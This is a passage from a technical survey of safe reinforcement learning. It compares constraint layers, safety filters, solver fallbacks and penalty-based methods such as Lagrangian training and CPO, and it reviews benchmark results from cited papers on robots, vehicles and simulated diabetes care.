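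### Answers computed in advance, and a plan for failure

Some controllers need no solver at run time. For a linear system with linear constraints, the solution of the QP is a different linear formula in each of finitely many regions, and an engineer can compute all the regions and formulas beforehand. At run time, the controller finds the current region and applies its formula. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* for a real electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. Their filter has 127 regions and takes at most 28.04 microseconds.

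The motor's state consists of two currents. With more state variables and constraints, the number of regions can quickly become too large to store, so Wabersich and colleagues suggest approximating the barrier function with a neural network instead. If the network's error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the machine converges to within about $\epsilon$ of the safe set but may leave the set itself. In their simulated steering task, a filter with the network took 5.47 milliseconds per step, only slightly less than the 5.95 milliseconds the exact filter took.

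A controller that has to run a solver needs a fallback for when the solver fails. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, build a filter for many vehicles with such a fallback. The exact constraints are nonconvex, so the filter solves a QP that approximates them and includes slack variables. It then checks the result against the exact constraints, without slack. If the check fails, the filter repairs the QP and tries again, up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the vehicle brakes to a standstill along its route.

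Braking always passes the check, because the filter accepts an action only if every vehicle could still brake safely afterward. An emergency stop that a controller simply tries when the QP fails has no such guarantee, since there may not be enough room left to stop. Braking can also serve as the fallback when the solver runs late, if the controller computes the braking command before it starts the QP.

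Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on recorded roundabout traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles. The filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than that of the human drivers. The proof covers only the sampling instants of an idealized vehicle model. It also assumes reliable communication with no delay, so it would not hold if a message about another car's position arrived late.

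A fixed default action is a much weaker fallback. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) point out that the safest action on a highway depends on things like the speed of the car ahead, and they conclude that no rule can specify a safe default for every situation. This is a good argument against always braking hard when the solver fails, but it is less convincing against Xu and colleagues' backup, which the filter has already checked for the current state.

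### When the layer returns no number at all

Wong and colleagues study a more abrupt failure, in which the layer outputs *NaN* ("not a number"), the value computers give undefined results such as zero divided by zero. This can happen when the solver inverts a nearly singular matrix, one in which some row is almost a linear combination of the others. In their driving example, it happened even when no one was trying to cause it.

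Two nearly identical limits can make the correction numerically unreliable. Suppose the heaters must satisfy $u_1+u_2\le3$ and $u_1+1.0001\,u_2\le3$, and a proposal violates both. The formula that Goel analyzes for correcting several limits together divides by the determinant of $AA^\top$, which is $10^{-8}$ here. The computer calculates this determinant by subtracting two products close to 4. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, adjacent numbers of that size are about $5\times10^{-7}$ apart, so the computed determinant may be zero or far too large.

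A careless safety check can also miss NaN. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a program that rejects an action only if its violation exceeds the tolerance will accept an action whose violation is NaN. The program should accept an action only if its violation is below the tolerance.

The *condition number* of a matrix is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector, and a high ratio means the matrix is close to singular. For the two limits above, it is about 40,000. Wong and colleagues add a step before the solver that caps this ratio at a bound $B$ by raising only the small stretching factors. In their experiments, caps between 2 and 200 prevented every undefined output. Networks trained with the cap also performed better than networks without it, perhaps because their gradients were more stable.

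The cap changes the problem the solver works on. With $B=200$, the heaters' matrix can change by up to 0.01, which shifts the computed totals by up to about 0.02 at settings of $(2,1)$. That may be harmless when the network has learned the matrix. If an engineer wrote the limits, the controller should check the result against the original limits and use its fallback if the check fails.

### Gradients of an unfinished solution

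Stopping early also distorts training. When a policy that is already over the heaters' limit raises both settings equally, implicit differentiation gives a gradient of zero, which is correct for the exact projection, but a Πnet layer that stops after three iterations passes on a ninth of the increase. The gradient is therefore that of a slightly different function from the one that produced the output. In general there is a second error, because Πnet puts its last iterate into a formula that holds only at convergence and then solves the resulting linear system approximately.

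Unrolling the three iterations gives the exact gradient of the actual output, but this can be less safe than implicit differentiation. If a warmer room earns more reward, the unrolled gradient favors larger proposals, because a ninth of each extra unit proposed remains in the output. The policy could learn to propose $(20,10)$ and receive a total of 6, twice the limit. Implicit differentiation would not push the policy in that direction. Πnet also lets the designer run more iterations in use than in training. This removes the excess, but a policy that has learned to depend on it will then perform worse than it did in training.

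## Training a policy through or around the layer

A designer can train a policy with a constraint layer in two ways. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, but the learner gets different information. Training *through* the layer treats it as part of the policy, so gradients pass back through the correction. Training *around* the layer treats it as part of the environment, so the learner proposes an action and observes only the outcome. This second method doesn't need the correction's gradient, so the layer can be any program that returns a permitted action.

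Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train two networks, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the total reward $Q(s,u)$ that will follow action $u$ in state $s$, and the actor shifts its action in the direction in which this estimate rises. When training goes through the layer, the gradient for the proposal $\hat u$ is

$$J^\top\,\nabla_u Q(s,u)\quad\text{at } u=P_C(\hat u),$$

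where $J$ is the Jacobian of the projection. When training goes around the layer, the critic takes the proposal itself as input and the actor follows the gradient of $\tilde Q(s,\hat u)$. No Jacobian appears, but the critic has to learn from experience what the layer does. If it learned this perfectly, $\tilde Q(s,\hat u)$ would equal $Q(s,P_C(\hat u))$, and by the chain rule the two gradients would be the same.

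### Action aliasing

With the heaters' limit $u_1+u_2\le3$, the layer projects the proposals $(2.5,1.5)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,3)$ to the same action, $(2,1)$. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. All three proposals lead to the same behavior and reward, so the learner gets no signal that $(2.5,1.5)$ is closer to satisfying the limit than $(4,3)$.

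Suppose the policy proposes $(3,2)$, but a cooler room would earn more reward and the best settings are $(1.5,0.5)$. At the output $(2,1)$, the reward rises fastest in the direction $(-1,-1)$. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The policy would have to lower both settings by more than 1 before the output changed, and a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. So the policy keeps proposing $(3,2)$ and the room stays too warm. As with the triangle, the policy can learn to move along the boundary but not back inside.

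At a corner of the feasible set, the whole gradient can vanish. With the limits $u_1\le1$ and $u_2\le1$, the layer maps every proposal with both settings above 1 to $(1,1)$, so the policy learns nothing from that state. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, observed this effect in a simulation where a policy distributes 150 rental bikes among five stations. The gradient was never zero at OptLayer's output but was mostly close to zero at its input, and the policy hardly improved. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals are likely to be far outside the feasible set.

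A policy trained around the layer would have the same problem with a perfect critic, because the critic's estimate would be flat in the direction $(1,1)$. Real critics fit a smooth function to limited data, which usually leaves some slope where there should be none. Markgraf and colleagues point out that such errors may help, although the slope may not point the right way.

### The same optimum by different routes

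Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the correction counts as part of the policy or part of the machine. In both set-ups, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a corrected action, and the corrected action to a reward and the next state, so a given network gets the same reward. Both set-ups also allow every permitted behavior, because the projection doesn't change permitted proposals. The proof assumes that the feasible set is convex and never empty.

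For some algorithms, training is also identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a *stochastic* policy, which outputs a probability distribution and samples a proposal from it. The critic estimates the value of states, not actions. If a proposal leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that proposal more likely. It uses the proposal's probability even when the layer counts as part of the policy, because corrected actions pile up on the boundary and their distribution generally has no formula. The update therefore doesn't use the layer's Jacobian.

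A deterministic policy outputs one action per state and learns from the critic's gradient, so it matters whether the policy is trained through or around the layer. Markgraf and colleagues tested this choice with TD3, a refined version of the algorithm that Dalal and colleagues used for their safety layer.

### Four tasks, with and without a penalty

The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point-like robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Markgraf and colleagues trained every version seven times. They also tested three ways to counter action aliasing, all based on the penalty $w\|\hat u-u\|^2$, which grows with the size of the correction.

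When training around the layer, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the critic's estimate falls as proposals move farther outside the set. This doesn't work when training through the layer, because the gradient still has to pass through the layer's Jacobian. One alternative is a *distance loss*, which adds the penalty directly to the actor's loss. In the heater example, it pulls the proposal from $(3,2)$ toward $(2,1)$. The pull shrinks to zero at the boundary, so with small steps the proposal never gets inside to $(1.5,0.5)$. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the total of all future penalties after a given proposal. The actor follows this critic's gradient, which doesn't pass through the Jacobian. Since the penalty critic also accounts for later corrections, it can push proposals into the interior.

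The table gives the average return of the TD3 policies, where higher is better. For versions with a penalty, it gives the return for the best of four weights $w$. The last column compares the training time of the versions trained through the layer with that of plain training around it.

| Task | Around, plain | Through, plain | Around, penalty | Through, distance loss | Through, penalty critic | Time, through the layer |
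|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0× |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0× |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7× |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5× |

Plain training through the layer performed clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several runs never converged. Adding a distance loss or a penalty critic restored performance. On each task, at least one of these two variants matched or beat training around the layer with a penalty, according to the paper's statistical tests.

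I would not read much into the smaller differences.

Returns varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the navigation task. Picking the best of four weights after seeing the results also favors the versions that have a weight to pick. On the quadrotor, training around the layer with a penalty had the best average return and took about a tenth of the time. The difference in time depends on the software. These experiments used the general-purpose package by Agrawal and colleagues, and Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers such as Πnet to reduce the difference.

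With A2C, where the two set-ups coincide, the effect of a penalty depended on the task. On the pendulum, a distance loss on the average proposal raised the return of plain A2C from −177 to −7.1. On the navigation task, plain A2C reached −19.5, better than any TD3 policy, and every penalty made it worse. The shortest safe path in that task runs close to the obstacles, so good actions are often on the boundary.

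### Remedies that bypass the Jacobian

The guarantee depends only on what the layer outputs, so training doesn't have to use the layer's true gradient. Lin and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical way to optimize within a constraint set. They first project the proposal and use the critic to find the direction in which the reward rises at the projected action. They then find the permitted action farthest in that direction, move a small fraction of the way toward it, and train the network to output the resulting point.

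For the heaters, with neither setting allowed to be negative, the projected action is $(2,1)$ and the direction is $(-1,-1)$. The permitted action farthest in that direction is $(0,0)$. Moving a tenth of the way there gives $(1.8,0.9)$, and training moves the network's proposal toward this target. Because the target is inside the feasible set, training can move the proposal back along the direction that the Jacobian maps to zero.

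On a simulated running robot with a limit on total power, this method reached a return of 6,513, compared with 2,747 for ordinary projection and 1,399 for OptLayer. Its uncorrected proposals broke the limit at only 3% of steps. But Lin and colleagues describe a flaw in the ordinary projection method used in this comparison. Its critic was trained only on corrected actions but was used to evaluate the actor's uncorrected proposals.

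*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this flaw matters. It compares 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, with ten training runs for each combination of algorithm and constraint. On a two-joint arm with a circular torque limit, the flawed version of TD3 had a return of −4.7. Training around the layer, with the critic trained on the proposals instead, raised the return to 17.8. Adding a penalty for violations raised it to 19.7, which the Frank–Wolfe method also reached.

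On the running robot with the same power limit that Lin and colleagues used, Frank–Wolfe scored 6,213 and training around the layer with a penalty scored 8,475. Soft actor-critic, which uses a stochastic policy, scored highest at 9,973, also trained around the layer with a penalty. Optimization layers were too slow to test on this robot at the usual batch size. With smaller batches they scored about 7,100 to 7,300, roughly the same as layers that scale actions toward an interior point, but the scaling layers took much less time. Kasaura and colleagues recommend soft actor-critic trained around the layer as a first choice, with or without the penalty.

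Training around the layer is less attractive with a *differentiable simulator*, which computes how the reward changes with each action by backpropagating through the physics. These gradients often speed up learning, but they have to pass through the projection. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues adapt safety layers to this setting by modifying the correction or its backward pass.

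A modified backward pass replaces the layer's Jacobian during training without changing its output. The simplest replacement is the identity matrix, which ignores the projection. For the heaters, the gradient $(-1,-1)$ would then reach the policy unchanged and bring its proposal back inside the feasible set. But if a warmer room earned more reward, the same replacement would push the proposal outward indefinitely. In Walter and colleagues' three simulated control tasks, training with their safeguards matched or beat training without any.

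### A soft penalty on top of a hard layer

Many of the best training methods for constraint layers include a penalty, even though the layers are meant to replace penalties. OptLayer is an early example. According to Markgraf and colleagues, its training took one step on the uncorrected action, with a penalty, and then another on the corrected action. The Frank–Wolfe method has no explicit penalty, but it also pulls the policy's proposed action toward a permitted one.

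When Pham and colleagues trained a two-joint arm without a layer, a penalty of 20 was too small to prevent collisions. With a layer, the penalty is no longer needed to prevent forbidden actions, so a badly chosen weight can lower the reward but doesn't make those actions possible. In principle it needn't lower the reward either, because a policy that proposes the best permitted action itself incurs no penalty.

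In practice the weight still matters. On the pendulum, the largest weight lowered the return of policies trained around the layer from −11.5 to −45.5, although the final policies never needed a correction. On the quadrotor, the same weight improved the return and cut corrections per test run from 194 to 46. Fewer corrections also mean that a slow or inaccurate solver can do harm less often.

### Does filtering limit what a policy can learn?

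Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that using a filter during training doesn't have to lower the performance a policy can finally reach. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because the filter keeps the learner from exploring part of the environment, and because a policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing forbidden actions, making the machine jerk back and forth at the boundary. The paper lists several others that make this assumption.

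Their theorem compares a policy trained around a filter with the best policy that never enters a failure state. If the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of that best safe policy's reward. This holds because the filter passes every safe action unchanged, so anything the best safe policy can do is also possible in the filtered environment.

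The theorem requires a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Every training run must start inside this set, the rewards must be bounded, and neither the machine's behavior nor the reward rule may change over time. The same filter must also run after training.

Most real filters are more cautious than this. With low barrier gains, for example, the cart could only approach the wall slowly, and training can't recover the lost time because the filter blocks the faster approach. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will get close to the optimum. The TD3 runs that failed to converge didn't find a good policy, although one was available.

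Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that either drives to a goal among pillars or circles quickly inside a square wall. Their predictive safety filter used a learned backup policy that stops the car. Training produced no violations in five runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. On the circling task, the filtered policy also learned faster, probably because it spent less time driving into the wall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter also sped up training of a planner for a drifting car, and it corrected the planner less as training went on.

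For complex robots, the filter is usually a learned approximation. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid with 29 joints to walk while keeping its body away from a protected region. The policy's reward contains no safety term, but the filter is a network trained with a penalty on predicted harm, so a soft penalty is still used, only now to train the filter instead of the policy. The robot stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to an ideal filter and state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned one.

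The clearest evidence that a policy should train with its filter comes from a simulated robot game in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Two four-legged robots raced to each other's end of a small field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the policies around this filter with no penalty for corrections. For comparison, they trained policies with four standard safe-learning methods and tested each with and without the same filter added afterward.

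The policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, while the best policy trained without it won 56.0%. Adding the filter after training made the other policies safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. With the filter added, one of them stayed safe in 91.5% of games, slightly more than the 90.0% of the policies trained with it, but won only 44.6%. So safety alone doesn't explain the difference in win rates. The other policies kept proposing actions that the filter overrode, while those trained with it had learned tactics that rarely triggered it. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of the strongest other policy from 68.1% to 46.0%.

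Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person, for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The robot trained with the filter achieved its goal in seven rounds in each role, while the best alternative did so in only slightly fewer, five as attacker and six as defender. The robot trained with the filter also broke a safety rule in three of its twenty rounds. The paper's theorem, which extends the single-robot result to games, assumes perfect filters and opponents that commit to playing safely, and neither held in this experiment.

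## Penalties and learned respect for constraints

According to Krasowski and colleagues, most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, which the policy learns to respect from experience. Most of this research uses no constraint layer.

### What a learned constraint doesn't need

Training with a penalty requires only a signal that a violation has happened, such as a bump sensor reading. The engineer does not have to model the machine or write a formula for the feasible set. For example, a layer that stops a robot from spilling a drink would need equations linking motor torques to the motion of the liquid, while a penalty needs only a way to detect spills. The policy can also work from camera images, because the engineer does not have to express the limit in terms of the robot's state. Tetteh and Fleming note in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*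 (2026) that SafeVLA applies constrained learning to a vision-language-action model.

The trained policy is an ordinary network, so the constraint adds no computation when the policy runs. The policy doesn't call a solver, which could finish late or find that the problem has no solution.

A learned policy can also plan around a limit. Its critic estimates future penalties, so training discourages actions that lead to penalties many steps later. Cinun and Hu argue in *SAFTER* (2026) that ordinary barrier filters enforce only instantaneous safety and ignore whether the machine can still recover. A filter can leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle forever, but a policy trained with penalties gets no reward there and can learn to go around. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines penalties with planning in a learned model of the environment to account for long-term risk. Accounting for future risk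 is mainly an advantage over simple filters added to finished policies, though. Cinun and Hu propose a filter with a backup plan, and a policy trained with its filter can also learn to avoid the limit.

### Fixed penalties

Suppose the best action without a limit is 3, the loss is $(u-3)^2$ and the limit is $u\le1$. With a squared penalty of weight $w$, training minimizes

$$(u-3)^2+w\max(0,\,u-1)^2,$$

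and setting the derivative to zero gives $u=(3+w)/(1+w)$. This is 1.18 for $w=10$ and 1.02 for $w=100$, but it never reaches 1. At the limit the penalty has zero slope while the loss is still falling, so a small enough violation always lowers the total.

An absolute-value penalty, $w\max(0,u-1)$, has a slope of $w$ as soon as $u$ exceeds 1. The minimum is at $u=3-w/2$ for weights up to 4 and at exactly 1 for any larger weight. Such a penalty is called *exact*. The threshold of 4 is the constraint's multiplier, or how steeply the loss falls at the limit. For this one problem, a heavy enough penalty gives the same answer as a projection.

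The result doesn't carry over to a trained network, partly because the threshold grows with the size of the correction, as it does for slack variables. If the best unconstrained action in another state is 11, the threshold there is 20, and a weight of 4 leaves the action at 9. A network also shares its weights between states. Suppose it can't distinguish two kinds of state and has to output the same action in both, but the limit applies in only 1% of them. The average loss is then

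$$(u-3)^2+0.01\,w\max(0,\,u-1),$$

and the penalty is exact only from $w=400$. If the 1% never appears in the training data, no weight is large enough.

Training also stops only near the minimum. With $w=10$ and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves $u$ up by about 0.04 when it is just below the limit and down by about 0.06 when it is just above, so $u$ keeps crossing the limit. Smaller steps reduce this error. A policy that explores by adding symmetric noise to an action of 1 exceeds the limit half the time.

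An excessive weight does no harm in the one-dimensional problem, but in reinforcement learning it can prevent the policy from learning the task, as it did for the two-joint arm of Pham and colleagues. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay in an area narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the constraint heavily. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem on a task with a simulated car, where a fixed weight either failed to satisfy the constraint or made the reward collapse. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can calculate the right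 weight from a safety requirement before training.

### A budget in place of a weight

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses a cost budget $d$ and the algorithm sets the penalty weight. The task is to maximize the expected total discounted reward $J_r$ while keeping the expected total cost $J_c$, discounted at the same rate, at or below $d$.

*Lagrangian training* turns this into an ordinary reward problem with an adjustable penalty. The policy maximizes $J_r-\lambda J_c$, and after each batch of experience the algorithm updates the weight:

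$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

So $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls when it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 and ends in a crash 2% of the time, while the slow one earns 5 and never ends in a crash. If the limit is an average of 0.01 crashes per trip, the best policy takes the fast route on half its trips. It earns 7.5 per trip on average and crashes on 1% of trips, which the limit permits because it applies only to the average.

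No fixed penalty produces this mixture reliably. The fast route is worth $10-0.02\lambda$, so the robot always takes it when $\lambda$ is below 250 and never when $\lambda$ is above 250. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, each update changes $\lambda$ by 10. Starting from zero, the robot takes the fast route for about 25 updates and then keeps switching between the two routes. Its crash rate alternates between 2% and zero, and the final policy depends on when training stops. A neural policy changes more gradually, but Lagrangian training also oscillates in practice.

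Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this using control theory. The update adds up past excesses, so $\lambda$ responds late and stays high after the excess is gone. Their method also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats both earlier updates as special cases.

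The cost estimates can also fail. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a run in which the critic estimated a total cost of about −800, although the true value had to be between 0 and 100. The policy was minimizing this estimate, and nothing kept the estimate from falling below zero, so the reward collapsed. Setting a floor of zero on the estimate prevents this.

### Constrained policy optimization

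Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to nearly meet the budget after every update, whereas Lagrangian training is designed to meet it by the end of training. Each CPO update maximizes the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the average difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities to at most $\delta$. If no such update exists, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost. CPO therefore constrains changes to the network's weights, whereas a constraint layer constrains each action.

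Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

$$J_c\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in the worst state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. It also assumes that each update solves its problem exactly. Because the practical algorithm relies on approximations and samples, Achiam and colleagues suggest constraining a quantity somewhat larger than the true cost.

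In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO) stayed close to the constraint limit on every task, while a Lagrangian method often over- or undershot it. But Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods on the Safety Gym benchmark. Achiam worked on both papers, so a careless implementation is unlikely to explain the difference.

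### From averages to every step

Several methods replace the average with a stricter requirement. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Once the budget is spent, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, which solves the problem only approximately. If the delivery robot's total penalty for a crash is $n$, the fast route is still the better choice for any $n$ below 250. If the crash rate were 1 in 5,000, $n$ would have to exceed 25,000 to change that, and the robot would have few crashes to learn from during training.

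Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, require that in each state the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stay within the budget. They enforce a linear approximation of this condition with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, using learned cost estimates. They prove that a policy within the budget stays within it if each update is small enough. If episodes last 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1 and the policy is 5 below its budget, an update may shift at most 2.5 millionths of the probability between actions in any state. Practical training uses much larger updates. The theorem also covers only the expected total cost.

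Another approach gives each state its own penalty weight, which suits problems where some states need much larger weights than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to output these weights by fitting it to target values instead of using the usual gradient update. It reports high returns within the cost limits on standard benchmark tasks. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an existing method to limit the probability of a violation during a run, and tests the result on humanoid and flying robots.

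*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) requires zero cost at every step with probability one. Ordinary Lagrangian training works badly here because the average cost can't be below a budget of zero, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise. The policy may remain unsafe if $\lambda$ starts too low, or stay overcautious if it starts too high. Each SB-TRPO update must achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction available at that step size, which leaves some room to improve the reward.

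### How far trained policies miss their limits

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in November 2019, gave this research a common set of tests. It has 18 main environments, each with separate reward and cost signals and a random layout in every episode. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium, is now the usual benchmark, often with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

Trained policies can meet such a budget on average. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Lagrangian method kept a four-legged robot with a speed limit at an average cost of about 20. Results on other tasks are worse. In the *GUARD* benchmark, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but had trouble learning the task on robot arms. Methods based on CPO kept their reward on more complex robots but became less safe.

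Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero and trained each method with five random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation, with the standard deviation across seeds. The number in parentheses is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | PPO with Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching a goal | 47% ± 13 (1.3) | 86% ± 5 (−1.3) | 68% ± 7 (1.6) |
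| Car reaching a goal | 45% ± 16 (1.2) | 82% ± 9 (−0.73) | 66% ± 8 (1.4) |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 58% ± 44 (510) | 100% ± 0 (880) | 100% ± 0 (860) |
| Swimming robot with a speed limit | 57% ± 42 (18) | 99% ± 3 (−3.8) | 98% ± 2 (48) |

On the two goal tasks, CPO was the safest of the three but earned negative reward. On the speed-limit tasks, the Lagrangian method's results varied so much that some seeds must have produced mostly safe policies and others mostly unsafe ones. None of the eleven methods in the full comparison came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when using their own method.

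An average cost also doesn't show how bad individual episodes can be. Tetteh and Fleming trained ten driving policies with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost budget of 25 on the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The policies exceeded the budget in 39.2% of 500 test episodes and exceeded 100, four times the budget, in 31.6%. Costs can't be negative, so the average must have been above 31, which is also over the budget. The policies also performed the task poorly, with an average return of −653, so longer training might have helped.

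These simulators assign a cost to a collision only when it happens. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get earlier warnings from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a race car about to crash. In a racing test, none of the scores rose before a collision. Adding a reward bonus based on CLIP reduced the share of MetaDrive episodes that exceeded four times the budget from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest setting, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. Two sets of training runs with the same configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on each setting, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

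A low cost may also mean that the policy does very little. In the racing test, no policy completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 episodes, and the methods with lower costs had mostly driven shorter distances.

### Outside the training conditions

A policy that stays within its budget in training may exceed it outside training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies that adapt to a task from their recent experience without changing their weights. On its test tasks, violation rates were between 14% and 19%, whether the penalty weight was adaptive or fixed.

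Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on simulated diabetes care, where a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others. Policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian kept blood glucose in the healthy range 85.3% of the time for the training patients but 75.2% for the new ones, below the 80% target. Six of the other seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points, and the remaining one did badly on all patients.

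The new patients may not account for the whole drop, because the policies trained on one-day episodes but were tested over seven days. Each policy also trained on a single patient, and a policy trained on many would probably show a smaller drop.

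## Experiments that compare layers with penalties

A constraint layer usually contains a model of the machine, while a penalty only signals that the policy has broken a limit. If the policy with the layer causes fewer violations, part of the improvement is due to the model. Even careful studies have this problem. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty-trained policies have the same tasks, task rewards and ten random seeds as the policies with the safety layer. On the quadrotor, they even start from a policy that can already follow a path. But their only information about safety is a fixed penalty of 1 or 1,000 each time the next state is outside the safe set.

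### Three corrections against no protection

Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with five algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used ten random seeds for each combination. For each task, they first computed a robust invariant set.

They compared three ways of using the set of permitted actions: projection, masking and *action replacement*, which replaces a forbidden action with either a random permitted one or the output of a backup controller. For continuous actions, their version of masking rescales the whole range of actions to fit inside a box of permitted ones. If a setting can range from 0 to 4 and the box covers 1 to 3, a proposed value of 4 becomes 3, and a proposed value of 3 becomes 2.5 even though 3 was already permitted.

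The policies in the comparison group had neither protection nor a penalty for violations. Their reward depended only on how close the machine stayed to its target state and how much effort it used. The benchmark therefore measures what a model and a correction add to ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether a penalty would have done as well.

None of the protected policies broke a limit during or after training. On the quadrotor, unprotected policies trained with TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% over 30 test episodes. But unprotected PPO with discrete actions had no violations in the same test. Its average reward was −0.11, compared with −0.13 when protected by random replacement, −0.25 by masking and −0.34 by projection. So a policy trained without a model can fly the quadrotor safely, although only one of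 the five algorithms produced such a policy.

Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and intervened less. With SAC, projection changed 52% of the actions and random replacement changed 5%. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting onto the edge of the permitted set often leaves very few permitted actions at the next step. When the cart rolls toward a wall, for example, the closest permitted action may bring it to the distance at which only full braking is still safe, while a random permitted action would usually brake earlier and leave some room.

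This probably also made the projection fail more often, because a tiny rounding error can make a very small set of permitted actions appear empty. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors often left the projection without a solution, so they had to fall back on an earlier solution or a backup controller. Because of these failures, the frequent interventions and the complicated implementation, they advise against projection unless an engineer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller, in which case it may be the most suitable method.

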